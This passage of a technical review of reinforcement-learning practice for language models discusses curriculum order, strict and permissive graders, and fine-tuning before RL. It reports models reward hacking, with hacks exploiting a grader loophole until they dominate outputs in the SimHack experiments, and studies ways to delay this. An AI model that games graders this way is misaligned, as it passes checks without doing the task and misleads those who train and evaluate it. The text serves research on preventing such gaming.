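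The direction of the effect makes sense, though, because hacking has a smaller advantage over honest attempts on easier problems. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles. If honest attempts always compile, they earn an average of 1.1 points at a 20% success rate and about 2.0 at the easier set's 49%. In the replicator model, the log-odds of hacking would initially rise about 36% more slowly on the easier set, and hacking's advantage would shrink further as the model got better at the problems.

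Training should not necessarily start with the easiest problems. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used the same kind of loophole and changed only the order of the problems. When the easiest problems came first, hacks made up at least half of the model's outputs earlier than with many of the other orders.

Deng and colleagues suggest that ordering problems from easy to hard leaves the hard ones until the end, when correct answers are rare and honest work earns little reward compared with a hack. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' result, because adding easy problems raises the average reward for honest work, whereas sorting a fixed set only moves that reward to the beginning. Where a loophole may exist, mixing easy and hard problems throughout training is probably safer than sorting them by difficulty.

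Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten training runs with a smaller model and used it to pick four promising orders. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones, including a random order. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before that point.

They also found that larger rollout groups could make hacking start earlier. Sampling more outputs raises the chance of a rare hack as well as a rare success.

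### Examples that meet the strict standard

Fine-tuning changes the policy itself so that it produces correct outputs often enough for the strict grader to reward them. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, applied fine-tuning to unlearning, where a model must stop revealing information about a particular subject. One of their graders was a strict rubric that rewarded useful general answers but not refusals or answers that revealed specific information.

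Training the original models with this rubric mostly failed. It worked in five runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, two with 1.5 billion, one with 3 billion and none with 7 billion. The larger models gave the forbidden details so consistently that there was often no better response to reinforce. In pilot runs with a simpler grader, increasing the group size from 8 to 32 didn't solve the problem.

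A short round of fine-tuning on general answers made good answers possible and the rubric usable at every model size, but 55% to 98% of answers still revealed the target information. After reinforcement learning, only 1% to 3% of answers to new questions revealed it, and 98% to 99% were helpful about the broader topic. A second judge labelled 61% to 83% of these answers as refusing or avoiding the question, though moving to a more general topic counts as avoidance.

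The examples should meet the standard that the grader will apply later. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) designed their training this way in *Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning*. Their model answers questions by searching Freebase, a database of about 950 million facts. The main reward requires the answer to be correct and every name in it to have appeared in the model's search results, so a correct guess from memory earns nothing.

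Yu and colleagues used the same rule to choose the fine-tuning examples. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt 6,000 questions up to twice each, and kept 4,006 solutions that met the rule and followed the required format. Reinforcement learning then used different questions. Fine-tuning never trained the model to guess from memory, so reinforcement learning didn't have to undo that habit.

They compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

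| Training | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | 49.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.4% |
| Both, with questions in random order | 66.4% |
| Both, hardest questions first | 64.9% |
| Both, easiest questions first | 70.7% |
| Both, favouring difficulty levels with success rates near one half | 71.4% |

The two stages clearly worked better together, but no run used looser rules to choose the examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shared standard contributed. The last method's advantage over random order also comes partly from using more compute. The comparison held only the number of updates equal, and by the end of training the last method used about 7,400 reasoning tokens per question, compared with 4,200 for random order. The benefit from putting easy questions first doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues' finding, since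 their grader had a known loophole and this experiment didn't measure hacking.

A shared standard helps only if it rejects the shortcuts, which the permissive test in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles did not.

### When a strict grader isn't enough

Sun and colleagues point out that easier problems that share the right skill with the target, like the REGEX family, aren't always available, whereas partial credit can use tests that already exist. The policy also has to solve the easier problems occasionally. The graph experiments used a single artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the approach works as well for mathematics or code.

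Correct examples may be missing too, especially for problems that no available model can solve and that are slow or expensive for people to solve. A strict filter worsens this shortage for the hardest problems. Gemini produced no acceptable solution for a third of Yu and colleagues' questions, so the fine-tuning examples probably included too few difficult ones. If there are also no easier problems to learn from, partial credit may be the only signal, although it failed on the PREPEND puzzles.

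None of these methods corrects a strict grader that rejects good answers. Replay saves only the answers that pass, and a filter removes good examples along with bad ones. Choosing problems by success rate can also go wrong. If a grader accepts only 40% of correct answers because it requires a particular format, a policy that always answers correctly but varies the format will appear to succeed 40% of the time. The system will then keep choosing problems the policy has already mastered, and the policy can learn only the format from them.

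In this case the designer should loosen the grader, and there is no reason to reverse the change later in training.
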